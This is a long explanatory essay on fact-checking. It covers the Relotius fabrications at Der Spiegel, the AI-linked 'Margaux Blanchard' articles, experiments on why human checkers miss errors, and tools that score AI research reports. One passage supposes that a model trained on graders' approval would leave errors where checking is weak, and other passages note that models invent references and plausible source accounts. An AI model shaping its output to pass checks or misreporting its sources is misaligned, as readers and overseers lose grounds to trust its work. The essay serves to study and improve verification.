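Relotius also seemed cautious. He once sent an editor a draft, saying he was unhappy with much of it but hadn't wanted to speculate beyond what the sources gave him. Klaus Brinkbäumer, then editor-in-chief, remembered wondering why a woman of nearly 100 living in the United States would comment on German party politics in an interview with Relotius. But Relotius had written doubts into the text and mentioned her lapses of memory. Brinkbäumer also had doubts about a report from an Iraqi prison, and Relotius had written those into the article too.

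His superiors admired him, and one member of his section called him the talent of the century. The commission asked experienced reporters whether it had surprised them that someone so young kept bringing back such extraordinary stories. Most said they had thought he was better than they were, or lucky. He objected when the letters page wanted to print criticism, and he interfered with the online publication or English translation of at least six articles, including one about Fergus Falls, a small Minnesota town whose residents could have read it in English.

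### Three warnings

The commission found three clear warnings, any of which could in theory have stopped Relotius. In November 2015 a reader used a simple Google search to check his short article about an Englishwoman who had used a First World War shell as a vase. The woman and the shell were real, but Relotius had apparently copied details from British newspapers, including a false claim that the shell was still live. The reader emailed the editors to say that the story had failed the check. Their office forwarded the email to Brinkbäumer and to Matthias Geyer, who ran Relotius's section, but the reader never received an answer.

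In April 2017 a crew from the magazine's television company went to Iraq to film a boy from Relotius's article about two brothers whom the Islamic State had used for suicide attacks. They found him, but his name and prison differed from those in the article, and the other boy was probably not his brother. A senior colleague is sure of having told one of the heads of Relotius's section, but all of them say they knew nothing about it. Relotius came to the editing room, explained away the discrepancies and persuaded the filmmaker to use the name from his article. The television staff didn't pursue it, partly because they assumed that the checking department had verified the story.

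The third warning came from Juan Moreno, a freelance reporter the section had paired with Relotius for the article "Jaeger's Border". Moreno travelled with migrants in Mexico while Relotius described a militia waiting for them on the American side. When Moreno saw the photographs, he found that the *New York Times* had identified the man Relotius called Chris Jaeger as Chris Maloof. He emailed his findings to the checker in confidence on 14 November 2018. The checker replied that the job was to verify the text in the normal way, and that beyond this one had to believe the author.

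Moreno told Geyer two days later, and on 18 November he sent written evidence. The commission thought an editor could have exposed Relotius at that point by messaging Maloof on Instagram or phoning the photographer. Instead, the editors gave Moreno's email to Relotius and asked for his response. They put the matter off until he came back from holiday. In the meantime, the magazine printed a cover story on climate change that began and ended with Relotius's scenes from the Pacific island of Kiribati, where he had never been.

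Moreno investigated in Arizona at his own expense. He showed a photograph of Relotius to Tim Foley, another man in the article, who said he didn't know him. Maloof said the same, and held up his hands to the camera to show they didn't have the tattoos Relotius had described.

Even these videos didn't settle the matter, because Relotius produced an email from Foley's wife suggesting that he had met Foley. She had actually written to ask how he could publish a long story about the group without having been there, and he had altered her message. He also had an email from a supposed militiaman. Moreno got a friend to create an address one digit different from the militiaman's and used it to tell the newsroom that everything Relotius said was true, and that "we killed three Mexicans today". This showed how easily Relotius could have faked his proof. On 13 December colleagues opened his email account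 and discovered the change to the message from Foley's wife, and he confessed.

Moreno got his evidence from people Relotius had no chance to brief, while all the evidence that had cleared Relotius came from Relotius himself. Schuler reports in *Telling it like it is* that Moreno had never met Relotius, had spoken to him by phone only once, and thinks this helped him.

### Where the checking effort went

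A checker who compares a text with published sources can confirm only published facts. In a report from the imaginary town of Eastmere, the checker could confirm the year of the street closures and perhaps the number of streets, but not what a mother told the reporter at the school gate. If the reporter invented the mother, a correct year and street name make her more believable. The Irish Times' *‘Say it like it isn’t’* describes how Relotius used precise and often banal details, which *Der Spiegel* prized as proof that its journalists had been close to the story.

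The department's rules reinforced this by calling for less verification of reportage than of news and by limiting the effort checkers should spend on descriptions of places and social settings. As a result, checkers spent the least effort on the passages where Relotius invented most freely. A desk short of time has good reason to set such limits, since these descriptions are slow to check and mistakes in them seldom lead to a lawsuit.

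Ullrich Fichtner, the incoming editor, defended the checkers by saying the trouble lay in on-the-spot reporting, where a magazine has to trust its staff. The blogger ayjay, in *advice for Der Spiegel*, agrees that nobody could find out which song was playing in an abortion clinic on the day Relotius claimed to have visited. But two residents of Fergus Falls listed many errors that a checker could have caught in Relotius's article about their town. Relotius had also reported a sign at the town limits telling Mexicans to keep out, which ayjay thinks was implausible enough to deserve a serious look. ayjay suspects that German checkers accepted such claims because they fit what the checkers already believed about rural America.

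The commission's findings support the critics. When the department rechecked Relotius's articles, it found that the responsible checker had missed errors that were glaring even by the softer standards for reportage. Its managers concluded that the checkers could have uncovered the fabrications by working very carefully, if they had been sceptical of what Relotius told them.

*Der Spiegel* normally gave articles to checkers who specialised in the subject, but since 2001 a single checker with one half-time colleague had handled the long reportages of Relotius's section, whatever the country or subject. This checker seldom consulted the specialists and settled many questions with writers orally, which left no record of what anyone had verified. Colleagues noticed "white" manuscripts with hardly any corrections. The department could make more than a thousand changes to one issue, so a nearly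 clean manuscript should have made somebody ask whether the article was unusually accurate or had been checked less thoroughly than usual.

It is hard to tell how much this one post and the rules each contributed to the failure, because both applied to the same articles. Checkers also described some more general problems to the commission. One said that, shortly before printing, editors "not infrequently" wanted facts bent until a text was only just no longer wrong. Another said that colleagues didn't report sloppy writers to their section heads because nobody wanted to be a telltale.

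### A random draw every week

The commission recommended random checks to try to make fabrication risky without treating every reporter as a suspect. Each Wednesday, software would pick a page number at random, and checkers would do an extended check of the article planned for that page. They would ask the reporter for notes, photographs and recordings, and for the contact details of the people in the article and of any translator or driver. Reporters wouldn't know in advance whose article would be chosen.

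Suppose a long reportage fills six of an issue's 120 pages, giving it a 5% chance of selection. After fourteen such articles, the chance that at least one of a reporter's pieces had been selected would be about 51% (1 − 0.95¹⁴). That is slow, and the checkers would still have to see through fake email and Facebook accounts like those Relotius set up for invented sources. But a writer who plans a long career can't count on never being selected.

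A second draw would choose one article a week to go unchecked, to stop writers from relying on the department to fix careless work. If the magazine had later gone back to the sources of both checked and unchecked articles, it could also have compared the two. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

Other proposals would reduce the author's control over the evidence:

- Specialists, not one permanent checker, should verify the section's articles.
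- Section heads or checkers should look into complaints about errors, instead of leaving them to the author.
- Before hiring a reporter, checkers should examine published articles that the applicant didn't choose to submit.
- Reporters should be able to prove that they visited the places they describe.

The rule about visits would have exposed the Kiribati scenes. It would not have been enough for the Fergus Falls article, because Relotius did spend 38 days there, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Phone calls to the people in that article would have been more useful.

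Fehrle reports that the magazine adopted stricter rules for documenting research and set up an ombuds office to follow up readers' doubts. Her account doesn't mention the weekly draw.

### Whether fraud is too rare to plan for

Fichtner's defence was that "cheating is the exception" and that suspecting a colleague of it isn't part of everyday journalism. A *New Republic* checker made a stronger version of this case in The Morning News' *The Facts of Life*, written after the *New York Times* reporter Jayson Blair was caught fabricating. The checker argued that most serious errors come from laziness and that checking is good at removing them. Against a clever fraud, checking is at best a deterrent, because a writer can forge notes and choose lies that no document contradicts. The checker used to invent ways of faking a fact as an exercise, and found that the deception would almost always succeed.

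The commission's search lends this some support. Besides Relotius, the commission could prove deliberate forgery by only one other writer, who had seriously falsified two of 43 articles. That count excludes undiscovered frauds, but they probably made up only a small part of what the magazine printed. A desk that questioned every writer as a suspect would spend most of its time on honest people and probably lose some of the help that writers now give it.

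The argument is weaker against measures that also catch honest mistakes. The American Prospect's *Ankush writes* argues that confirming that quoted people exist matters more than checking their quotations with them. Looking someone up takes a few minutes and can also correct a misspelled name or an outdated job title. In addition, a single fraud can do far more damage than an ordinary mistake.

Because fabricators are rare, one odd finding shouldn't alarm a checker, but several should. Suppose one reporter in 1,000 is a fabricator, and a checker finds a person nobody can trace in one honest story out of 20 but in half of a fabricator's stories. Each such finding multiplies the odds of fabrication by ten. After one, the odds are still about 100 to 1 that the reporter is honest. After three they are even, and after four they are 10 to 1 that the reporter is a fabricator. These numbers are invented,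 but they show the value of keeping a record of such findings. At *Der Spiegel*, Geyer almost certainly received the first warning as well as the third, but they came three years apart, and he told the commission that he couldn't remember the first.

### Margaux Blanchard

In 2025 several publications bought articles from a freelance writer called Margaux Blanchard, who may never have existed. Tobitt (2025), in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, found at least six that had published articles under her name. In May, *Wired* ran one about couples who marry inside online games such as Minecraft. It quoted a 34-year-old officiant in Chicago who seems not to exist, and other people Tobitt couldn't trace either. Two other outlets followed up the story before *Wired* withdrew it two weeks later.

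*Wired* later published an explanation, quoted at length in Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*. It said the pitch had "all the hallmarks of a great Wired story", the writer answered editing notes promptly and pleasantly, and nothing raised an alarm. But the article did not get a proper fact-check or a final edit from a senior editor. *Wired* had a sensible rule that first-time contributors should generally get both, but its editors failed to follow it.

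An editor at *Wired* became suspicious of Blanchard when the writer couldn't supply the information the magazine's payment system required and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. The editor ran the text through two AI-detection tools, and both classified it as probably human-written. *Wired* concluded that AI had fabricated the story only after looking more closely at the details and corresponding more with the writer. Its head of research did further checks before the magazine retracted the story.

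Jacob Furedi, who edits the magazine *Dispatch*, questioned Blanchard more closely before buying anything. Blanchard had offered him a report from Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado where investigators trained on human remains. The town doesn't exist. When Furedi said he couldn't find it, Blanchard replied that it wasn't advertised, and described piecing the story together from public records requests, former trainees and a retired miner. Furedi asked to see the records requests, but Blanchard's next reply didn't address this.

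Another editor turned down a vague pitch from Blanchard and gave a made-up example of the kind of person a good article would feature. Blanchard wrote back promising to interview that person.

Relotius benefited from his reputation. Blanchard had none at first, but each published article made the next editor less suspicious. An editor who had rejected one of Blanchard's pitches admitted that bylines in well-known publications might have been persuasive. Nobody has established who was behind the name or how much of the work a person did.

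The case also weakens the argument that relies on fabrication being rare. In City AM's *Mass hallucinations*, a desk head at a British tabloid describes receiving "a blizzard" of AI-written pitches. Inventing a source used to take some effort and put a writer's career at risk, but now it takes a few seconds, and the person doing it can try again under another name.

### When the author is a language model

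A language model that writes a research report also supplies most of what a reader needs to check it, including the references, the quotations, and remarks about which points are certain or doubtful. A reader who uses those remarks to decide what to check is letting the author direct the checking, as Relotius's checker did.

The remarks may still be useful. Suppose a report contains 300 claims, of which 15 are wrong, and the model marks 30 claims as uncertain. If five of the errors are among those 30, one marked claim in six is wrong, compared with one in 27 of the rest, so it makes sense to check the marked claims first. But a reader who checks only those will miss ten of the 15 errors, so some of the unmarked claims are worth testing too. How well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy has to be measured, and a modest tone is no evidence of it, as Brinkbäumer found.

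Asking a model to defend a claim has the same limits as asking Relotius or Blanchard, because a model can give a fluent account of where a figure came from whether or not the account is true. The answer helps if it leads to a document the reader can open without the model's help. Precise detail is not reliable evidence that a claim is true either, as Deloitte's invented references showed.

Relotius and an AI model differ in motive. Relotius knew which parts of his stories were false and protected them. A model need not intend to deceive anyone, and may invent a reference even when a real one would have served just as well, so its errors can turn up in places that are easy to check. Deloitte's report cited a book that any librarian could show didn't exist, which Relotius would hardly have done. Looking up references is therefore better at catching a careless model than a careful fraud.

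A reader of an AI report also has an advantage over *Der Spiegel*'s checkers, to whom Relotius could always say that he had been there. If a model only searched the web, any scene or conversation its report describes should appear in some document.

A checker of AI documents, however, can't rely on deterrence. The weekly draw was meant to frighten reporters who could lose their careers, and a model has no career to lose. Trivial details in human writing also tend to escape suspicion because no one seems to have a reason to make them up, but a model can make up details without a reason.

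Once *Der Spiegel* knew that Relotius had forged an email, it had reason to distrust everything he had written. By contrast, an invented reference in an AI report may come from a single step, as Deloitte said of its own, and the rest of the text could be sound. The invented reference is a reason to check everything produced in the same way, but the reader may not know what that includes.

Errors could collect where checking is hard even if a model has no intent to deceive. If developers train a model on the approval of graders who check names and dates but not the reasoning that connects them, the training will remove more of the errors that graders notice than of those they miss. The model's documents would then be more like Relotius's articles, with accurate details around the parts that nobody had checked.

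## Experiments on missed errors and fatigue in human checkers

The checker responsible for Relotius's articles missed errors that colleagues later found glaring, but nobody knows what share of errors that checker normally caught. Experimenters can measure a detection rate by planting errors in a text, though nobody seems to have published such an experiment with professional fact-checkers. The results below come from scientists reviewing papers, students inspecting spreadsheets, and people searching pictures for weapons, tumours or the letter T, so applying them to fact-checking takes some care.

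### Peer reviewers and deliberately flawed papers

Peer reviewers are researchers who read a scientific paper before a journal's editors decide whether to publish it. In the 1990s Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. According to *Peer review* (Smith, 1997), the median reviewer spotted two of the errors, nobody spotted more than five, and 16% spotted none.

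*Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (Godlee, 1998) mainly tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made any difference to how many errors they detected. One group didn't know they were taking part in a study, and they did not perform significantly differently from the others.

A larger *BMJ* trial gave similar results. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. On average they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%.

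These rates may be too low, because the researchers could count only the errors that reviewers wrote down. A reviewer who discovers that a trial assigned patients to treatments unfairly has enough reason to reject the paper, and may not list its other faults. But this can't explain all the missed errors, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did, and under 40% of them mentioned the unfair assignment. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that reviewers spent almost two hours on a paper, so they weren't just skimming.

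The *BMJ* reviewers who took a short training course found about three of the nine major errors soon afterwards, compared with 2.1 in the control group, but the difference had disappeared six months later. *Impact of interventions* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on the quality of their reports, although the estimate was imprecise.

Reviewers could have found most of these errors by thinking about the text, without opening a source. Such errors resemble the claim that street closures made Eastmere's children safer, when injuries had fallen just as fast elsewhere in the town. In an earlier experiment with a fictitious manuscript, 68% of reviewers didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions (*Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*). An error like that matters most to someone who plans to act on the conclusions.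 The experiments provide much less evidence about how often a checker with the source open will notice a wrong number.

### Thirty-nine contradictions in one paper

Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, asked 260 readers, from medical students to professors, to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures of a published report on stem cell treatment for heart failure. The discrepancies, meaning statements that cannot both be true, were already in the report when it was published. In one table, a measurement fell by 7, from 1,546 to 1,539, but the change was given as −29.3. Another table put 18.1% of a group of 200 patients in one category, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5% of the group.

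The average reader found fewer than two of the 39 discrepancies, a detection rate of 4.7%, and 62% of readers found none. Even the most frequently noticed discrepancy was missed by 82% of readers. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a scale with no negative values.

Half the readers were medical students, and the typical reader spent only 20 minutes on the paper. But readers who had published research and took at least that long still found only 11.5% of the discrepancies. When Cole and colleagues later asked readers what they had been doing, only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both main tables. Many had been thinking about the paper's conclusions or comparing the two groups of patients. They had stopped checking the paper and were just reading it, which could easily happen to somebody checking an interesting report.

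Three scientists with more practice did much better in about the same time. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* (Cole, Nowbar and colleagues, 2015), they independently read 100 trial reports, typically taking 23 minutes over each. With a senior colleague's help, they ended up with 479 discrepancies, of which each of the three had found about 46% on average. That figure overstates how well they did, because it leaves out any discrepancies that all four missed. Even so, knowing exactly what to look for probably helped more than a few extra minutes would have.

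Their results also bear on magazine editors' assumption that small errors are a sign of serious ones. Half of the 100 reports had been retracted, most often for misconduct, and the three scientists didn't know which. They found discrepancies in 84% of the retracted reports and 48% of the others, and three or more discrepancies in 70% of the retracted reports and 34% of the others.

So small contradictions carry some information, but not much. If one report in 100 deserved retraction, finding three or more discrepancies in a report would raise the probability that it deserved retraction from 1% to only about 2%. That justifies asking for the raw data, as the researchers recommend, but not discarding the report.

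### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why British airmen watching radar screens missed German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In one of his laboratory tasks, people watched a pointer move around a clock-like dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed more double steps as time went on, and the decline in detection was clear after the first half hour. Psychologists call such a decline during a monotonous watching task the vigilance decrement. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites an experiment in which detection fell by 15% within 30 minutes.

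Klein and Feltmate (2025) review 75 years of this work in *The vigilance decrement*. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on people's performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance. Urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

Psychologists still disagree about what changes in the watcher. One possibility is a loss of sensitivity, so that signals become harder to tell from everything else. The other is a stricter criterion, which means that people can still tell the difference but want to be surer before they report anything. To separate the two, researchers calculate a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

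d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose someone reports 80% of the signals in the first half hour and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other events. In the second half hour, these rates fall to 60% and 3%. d′ is about 2.1 in both periods (0.84 + 1.28, then 0.25 + 1.88). This person has become more reluctant to report signals but can distinguish them from other events just as well. If the false alarm rate had stayed at 10%, d′ would have fallen to about 1.5.

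Most studies in the 1960s and 1970s pointed to a stricter criterion. A 1995 review of 42 studies found that sensitivity often fell too. Critics replied that many watchers raise almost no false alarms to begin with, so their false-alarm rate can barely fall, and a stricter criterion can look like lost sensitivity. For a fact-checker, a stricter criterion would mean letting through a doubtful sentence late in the day that they would have queried in the morning. A fixed rule, such as querying every figure that doesn't appear in the cited source, could help.

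It isn't clear how much of this applies to reading. Mackworth's signals disappeared at once, whereas a sentence stays on the page. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when signals remain in view. Readers can still lose concentration, as Huang and colleagues' annotators did. But nobody has shown that detection falls by 15% in half an hour when people check documents, so it would be a mistake to plan checking sessions around that figure.

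In a 1979 analysis, sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard they held in memory. Later studies found losses in other tasks too, so the rule isn't reliable. Still, the 1979 result suggests an easy precaution, which is to put the report and the source side by side so the checker doesn't have to remember a figure while looking for it.

### Errors missed because they are rare

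A different problem is the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. In experiments led by Jeremy Wolfe, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Many researchers have since reproduced the effect. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) analyze 62 comparisons from 29 publications and write that rarity alone can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%.

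Radiologists and airport security officers show much the same pattern as novices in these experiments. Targets are even rarer in real screening. About three or four in every 1,000 women who have a screening mammogram in North America have cancer (*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*). Radiologists miss as many as 30% of targets, and one test of baggage screeners found a miss rate of 95%, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Rarity alone can't explain those figures, since a real tumour or a hidden weapon may also be harder to see than a laboratory target.

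People miss rare targets partly because they give up sooner when they expect to find nothing. Eye-tracking studies cited in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* indicate that in more than a third of missed cancers, the radiologist never looked directly at the area around the cancer. People also require more evidence before they call something a target. A third explanation is mind wandering, which Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) call the primary cause in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on an experiment with 60 people.

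Problems are common in the drafts that magazine checkers review. In Shapiro's old study, about 36 of every 100 items that checkers stopped to examine had a problem. If an AI report contains 15 errors among 300 claims, only 5% are wrong, and a person checking it may go through 20 correct claims before reaching an error.

The effect could also cancel some of the benefit of better AI systems. Suppose a weaker system's report contains 20 errors and the checker misses 10% of them, leaving two. A better system's report contains six errors, but the checker has become used to finding few errors and misses a third of them, which also leaves two. These numbers are invented, and no one has tested this with text, but they show why a checker who did well with poor documents may not do as well with good ones.

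The effect may be smaller in fact-checking. In recent experiments on spotting road hazards and abnormal blood cells, people became more reluctant to report rare targets only if they learned after each answer whether they had been right. They seem to have stopped expecting targets because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Fact-checkers seldom get such feedback.

Comparing a claim with a source also differs from scanning a picture, so giving up early would take a different form. A checker might open the Eastmere Transport Office's document, see "40%" on the second page and tick the claim, without reading on to learn that the figure covers adults as well as children.

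### Boredom, overload and distress

People often use "fatigue" for several problems that need different remedies. Boredom comes from too little happening, as in Mackworth's task, and interruptions and variety help. Overload comes from having too much to do in the time available, and extra breaks won't cure it if they leave the checker with the same work and fewer hours. Distress comes from the material or from other people, for instance when a political fact-checker watches footage of a killing or receives threats. A distressed checker deserves help even if their work is still accurate.

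We would therefore learn something about fact-checkers' working conditions from a survey of burnout, but little about how many errors they miss unless the survey measured that too. The limited evidence from fact-checkers mostly concerns overload. Borel and colleagues and Sehat and colleagues heard complaints about capped hours and payment by the piece, but neither study counted missed errors.

Checking more slowly doesn't always catch more errors. Readers who spent longer on the heart failure paper found more discrepancies, but the correlation was weak (0.22). In Wolfe's experiments, forcing people to take longer over difficult images didn't reduce the number of targets they missed. More time helps if the checker spends it on something new, such as opening another source.

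"Decision fatigue", the idea that making many decisions in a row makes the later ones worse, is more controversial. The best-known evidence is a 2011 study of parole hearings in Israel, which reported that judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none at the end, and about 65% again after a meal break. Critics pointed out that the order of cases wasn't random, because prisoners without lawyers, who usually fail, tended to come last. In 2016, more than 20 laboratories repeated an experiment on the related theory that self-control runs down with use, and found an effect close to zero.

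It still makes sense to start with the claims that could do the most harm. That advice doesn't depend on decision fatigue, since a checker can run out of time without being tired.

### What a second reader adds

If two people work independently and each find 60% of the errors in a text, together they will find 84%, provided they miss the same errors only as often as chance would predict. Each misses 40% of the errors, so both miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4).

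That case is optimistic. Suppose instead that half of the errors are easy and each reader finds 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each reader finds only 30%. Each reader still finds 60% overall. Together they find 99% of the easy errors but 51% of the hard ones, or 75% of all errors. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second reader finds no additional ones.

| For every 100 errors | Found by both | Found by only one | Found in total |
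|---|---|---|---|
| All errors equally hard to find | 36 | 48 | 84 |
| Half easy, half hard | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Readers miss the same errors | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Of the 479 discrepancies in the trial reports, 299 were found by only one of the three scientists, 78 by two, and 69 by all three. The senior scientist found the remaining 33. An average pair of the three would have found 72%, almost exactly what chance would predict if each found 46%. But if all four missed another 200 discrepancies, each scientist's true rate would be 33%, and a pair would find 51% instead of the 54% that chance predicts.

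Raymond Panko found more overlap in a spreadsheet experiment published in 1999. Sixty students looked for eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%. Three people who each found 63% independently would be expected to find 95% between them. Almost all of the groups' gain came from pooling what their members had already found alone, so two readers can combine their lists without meeting.

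Double reading works less well when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites Wolfe's finding that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that other experiments have found a benefit from double reading, and calls the evidence inconclusive.

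When nobody has time to read the whole document, a second reading of one part also takes time away from the rest. If two colleagues each have time to check half of a report and both check the same half, they find at best 84% of the errors there, or 42% of all the errors if these are evenly spread. If they check different halves, they find 60% of all the errors. Dividing the report therefore finds more errors, and a second reading is worthwhile mainly for the few claims on which a decision depends.

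The second reader should start with an unmarked copy, because the first reader's ticks would show which claims seemed fine. Choosing readers who know different things may also help. A statistician and a transport planner would probably miss different errors in the Eastmere report, although none of these experiments tested such a pairing. Software can also serve as a second reader, but the person may accept its results too readily, which is known as automation bias.

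### Checklists and separate passes

A line-by-line check tends to miss omissions, but a checklist can prompt the checker to look for them. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, gave 119 beginners an online checklist and a short training module. Each beginner checked one report of a medical trial for eight kinds of essential information, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. They also compared the trial's main outcome with the one the researchers had registered in advance, since researchers sometimes switch outcomes.

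| | Beginners with the checklist | The journals' usual reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete information they noticed | 86% | 20% |
| Complete information they wrongly called incomplete | 39% | 23% |
| Switched outcomes they noticed | 61% | 11% |
| Unchanged outcomes they wrongly called switched | 23% | 2% |

The comparison is unfair to the usual reviewers, because nobody had asked them to check these items and they may have noticed gaps they didn't think worth mentioning. But that is one reason to use checklists, since experienced people who read without one apparently don't report most of the missing information, and some probably never look for it.

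The beginners' success came with more false alarms. This trade-off may be worthwhile in fact-checking, because a false alarm usually takes a few minutes with a source to resolve. It would be less worthwhile if the checker had 300 claims and time to investigate only ten queries.

A checklist helps only if it includes the right questions. *Der Spiegel*'s list for hurried checks starts with times and dates, and would not have prompted a checker to ask what happened to injuries on Eastmere's other streets. The question "Compared with what?" would be more useful for checking a policy report.

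Some checkers go through a text once for numbers, again for quotations and again for the argument. There seems to be no good trial of this practice, but an experiment on searching pictures offers indirect support. In *How did I miss that?*, people looked for specific objects and for anything in broad categories at the same time. When the two kinds of target were equally common, people missed 9% of the specific targets and 23% of the broad ones. When only a fifth of the targets were broad, they missed 5% of the specific targets and 37.5% of the broad ones.

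A wrong date resembles a specific search target, while a misleading comparison is more like a broad one. If that analogy holds, a person checking for both at once will miss more of the misleading comparisons, especially after finding several wrong dates. A separate pass for comparisons might prevent this. It would also have suited the readers of the heart failure paper, most of whom never checked both tables properly. But every extra pass takes time, and splitting a search into parts doesn't reliably help. When experimenters showed people half of each display and then the other half, the prevalence effect was just as strong.

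### Planted errors as a running test

Airports in many countries test their baggage screeners during ordinary work. Software called Threat Image Projection adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports it, the system reveals that it was a test. Managers use the results to track each screener's performance and decide who needs more training.

Planted targets may also make people better at finding real ones. Wolfe tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect, and the only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people after each image whether they were right. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a T among a dozen L-shaped figures. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays with feedback, either in one burst or scattered among the others, helped students find more of the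 Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

However, when students had to look for both a T and an O, planting more of one letter helped mainly with that letter. Testing fact-checkers with misspelled names may therefore mainly teach them to look for misspelled names. Planted errors need to resemble the ones that matter, such as a citation to a real source that doesn't support the claim.

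It is also unclear whether planting errors is better than adding a second reader. Chen and Howe compared the two for the same amount of work, using simple images that stood in for mammograms. Either two people examined every image, or one person did and the time saved went to extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. People who saw the extra images found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing sign that they had become better at distinguishing images with targets from those without. Only 14 people examined the images in pairs, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

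Planted errors can measure how well someone checks, even if they don't improve the checking. A colleague could change ten claims in a copy of an AI report, keep a list of the changes and see how many the checker finds. If the checker finds six, the best estimate of the detection rate is 60%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Repeating the test on several reports would narrow that range enough to help calculate how much confidence to place in a partial check that finds no errors. The colleague has to reverse all ten changes afterwards, including the four the checker missed.

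## Measurements of where long AI documents go wrong

Anyone who plants errors in an AI report to test its checker should copy the kinds of mistakes such reports contain. Researchers have measured these mistakes mostly with software, because checking thousands of reports by hand would cost too much. Published error rates range from under 1% to over 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted as an error and how they looked for it.

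### The share of claims that evidence supports

The usual method comes from FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023. They had language models write short biographies, split each one into single facts and compared the facts with Wikipedia. The score is a proportion:

score = claims the evidence supports ÷ all claims checked

ChatGPT scored 58%. A year later, Wei and colleagues at Google replaced Wikipedia with web search as the source for checking facts. Their method, SAFE, uses a language model to split the text into facts, run a series of Google searches on each one, and judge it from the snippets, the few lines of text under each search result.

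This works fairly well for a birth date, which usually appears in one sentence somewhere. A claim in a research report may depend on a table deep inside one paper and a definition in another. It may also have no citation of its own. DEER, the benchmark from Han and colleagues, deals with missing citations by tracing each sentence back to the earlier sentences it depends on:

sources to check = the sentence's own citations + the citations of the earlier sentences it relies on

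The software then opens those sources and looks for support. Han and colleagues use the results to score each system out of ten, across 50 report-writing tasks in 13 fields. On information integrity, GPT-5.2 scored 2.1 with reasoning but no web search, and 5.6 with both. OpenAI's deep research system scored highest, at 7.0. A model that can't open web pages has trouble citing them correctly, so GPT-5.2's low score without search doesn't mean that most of its claims were false.

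These marks combine several measures, so they can't be read as error rates. Huang and colleagues report something closer to an error rate. Specialists judged claims from 20 reports, then revised their verdicts over three rounds as software proposed corrections. Excluding planted errors, 27% of the claims in the main test set were unsupported, meaning the evidence contradicted them or was inconclusive. The researchers had picked important or risky claims, so the rate for whole reports is probably lower.

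### Errors made by the scoring software

Splitting a text into separate claims can remove the part that is wrong. A program might split "Injuries fell because Eastmere closed the streets" into two claims, that Eastmere closed the streets and that injuries fell. Both are true, but neither includes the false claim that the closures caused the fall in injuries.

Programs also miss claims. GPT-5-mini, which DEER uses to extract claims, found about five per paragraph where human annotators found seven. Some of its claims were broader, so it still covered 91% of what the annotators had found. At that rate, about 27 claims in a 300-claim report would go unchecked.

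Judging claims causes bigger problems. Huang and colleagues ran SAFE on their claims, along with their own program, DeepFact-Eval, which reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about each one. SAFE's verdicts were right 56% of the time, and DeepFact-Eval's were right 87% of the time when it used GPT-5. Their published results imply that both programs passed about a fifth of the unsupported claims. They differed on the supported claims, of which SAFE rejected 59% and DeepFact-Eval 8%.

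The table applies those rates to an imaginary report with 300 claims, 15 of them wrong.

| | SAFE | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims rejected | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Correct claims rejected | 169 of 285 | 23 of 285 |
| Share of rejected claims that are really wrong | 7% | 34% |
| Score the report would get | 40% | 88% |
| Score it deserves | 95% | 95% |

SAFE does badly because it tends to call a claim unsupported when its search finds no matching snippet. The older model it ran on, GPT-4.1, explains little of the gap, since DeepFact-Eval was right 83% of the time with the same model. Other programs err in the opposite direction. GPT-Researcher, a deep research system that Huang and colleagues turned into a checker, accepted 99% of the good claims, but a third of the claims it accepted were unsupported. It too readily counted sources on roughly the right topic as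 support.

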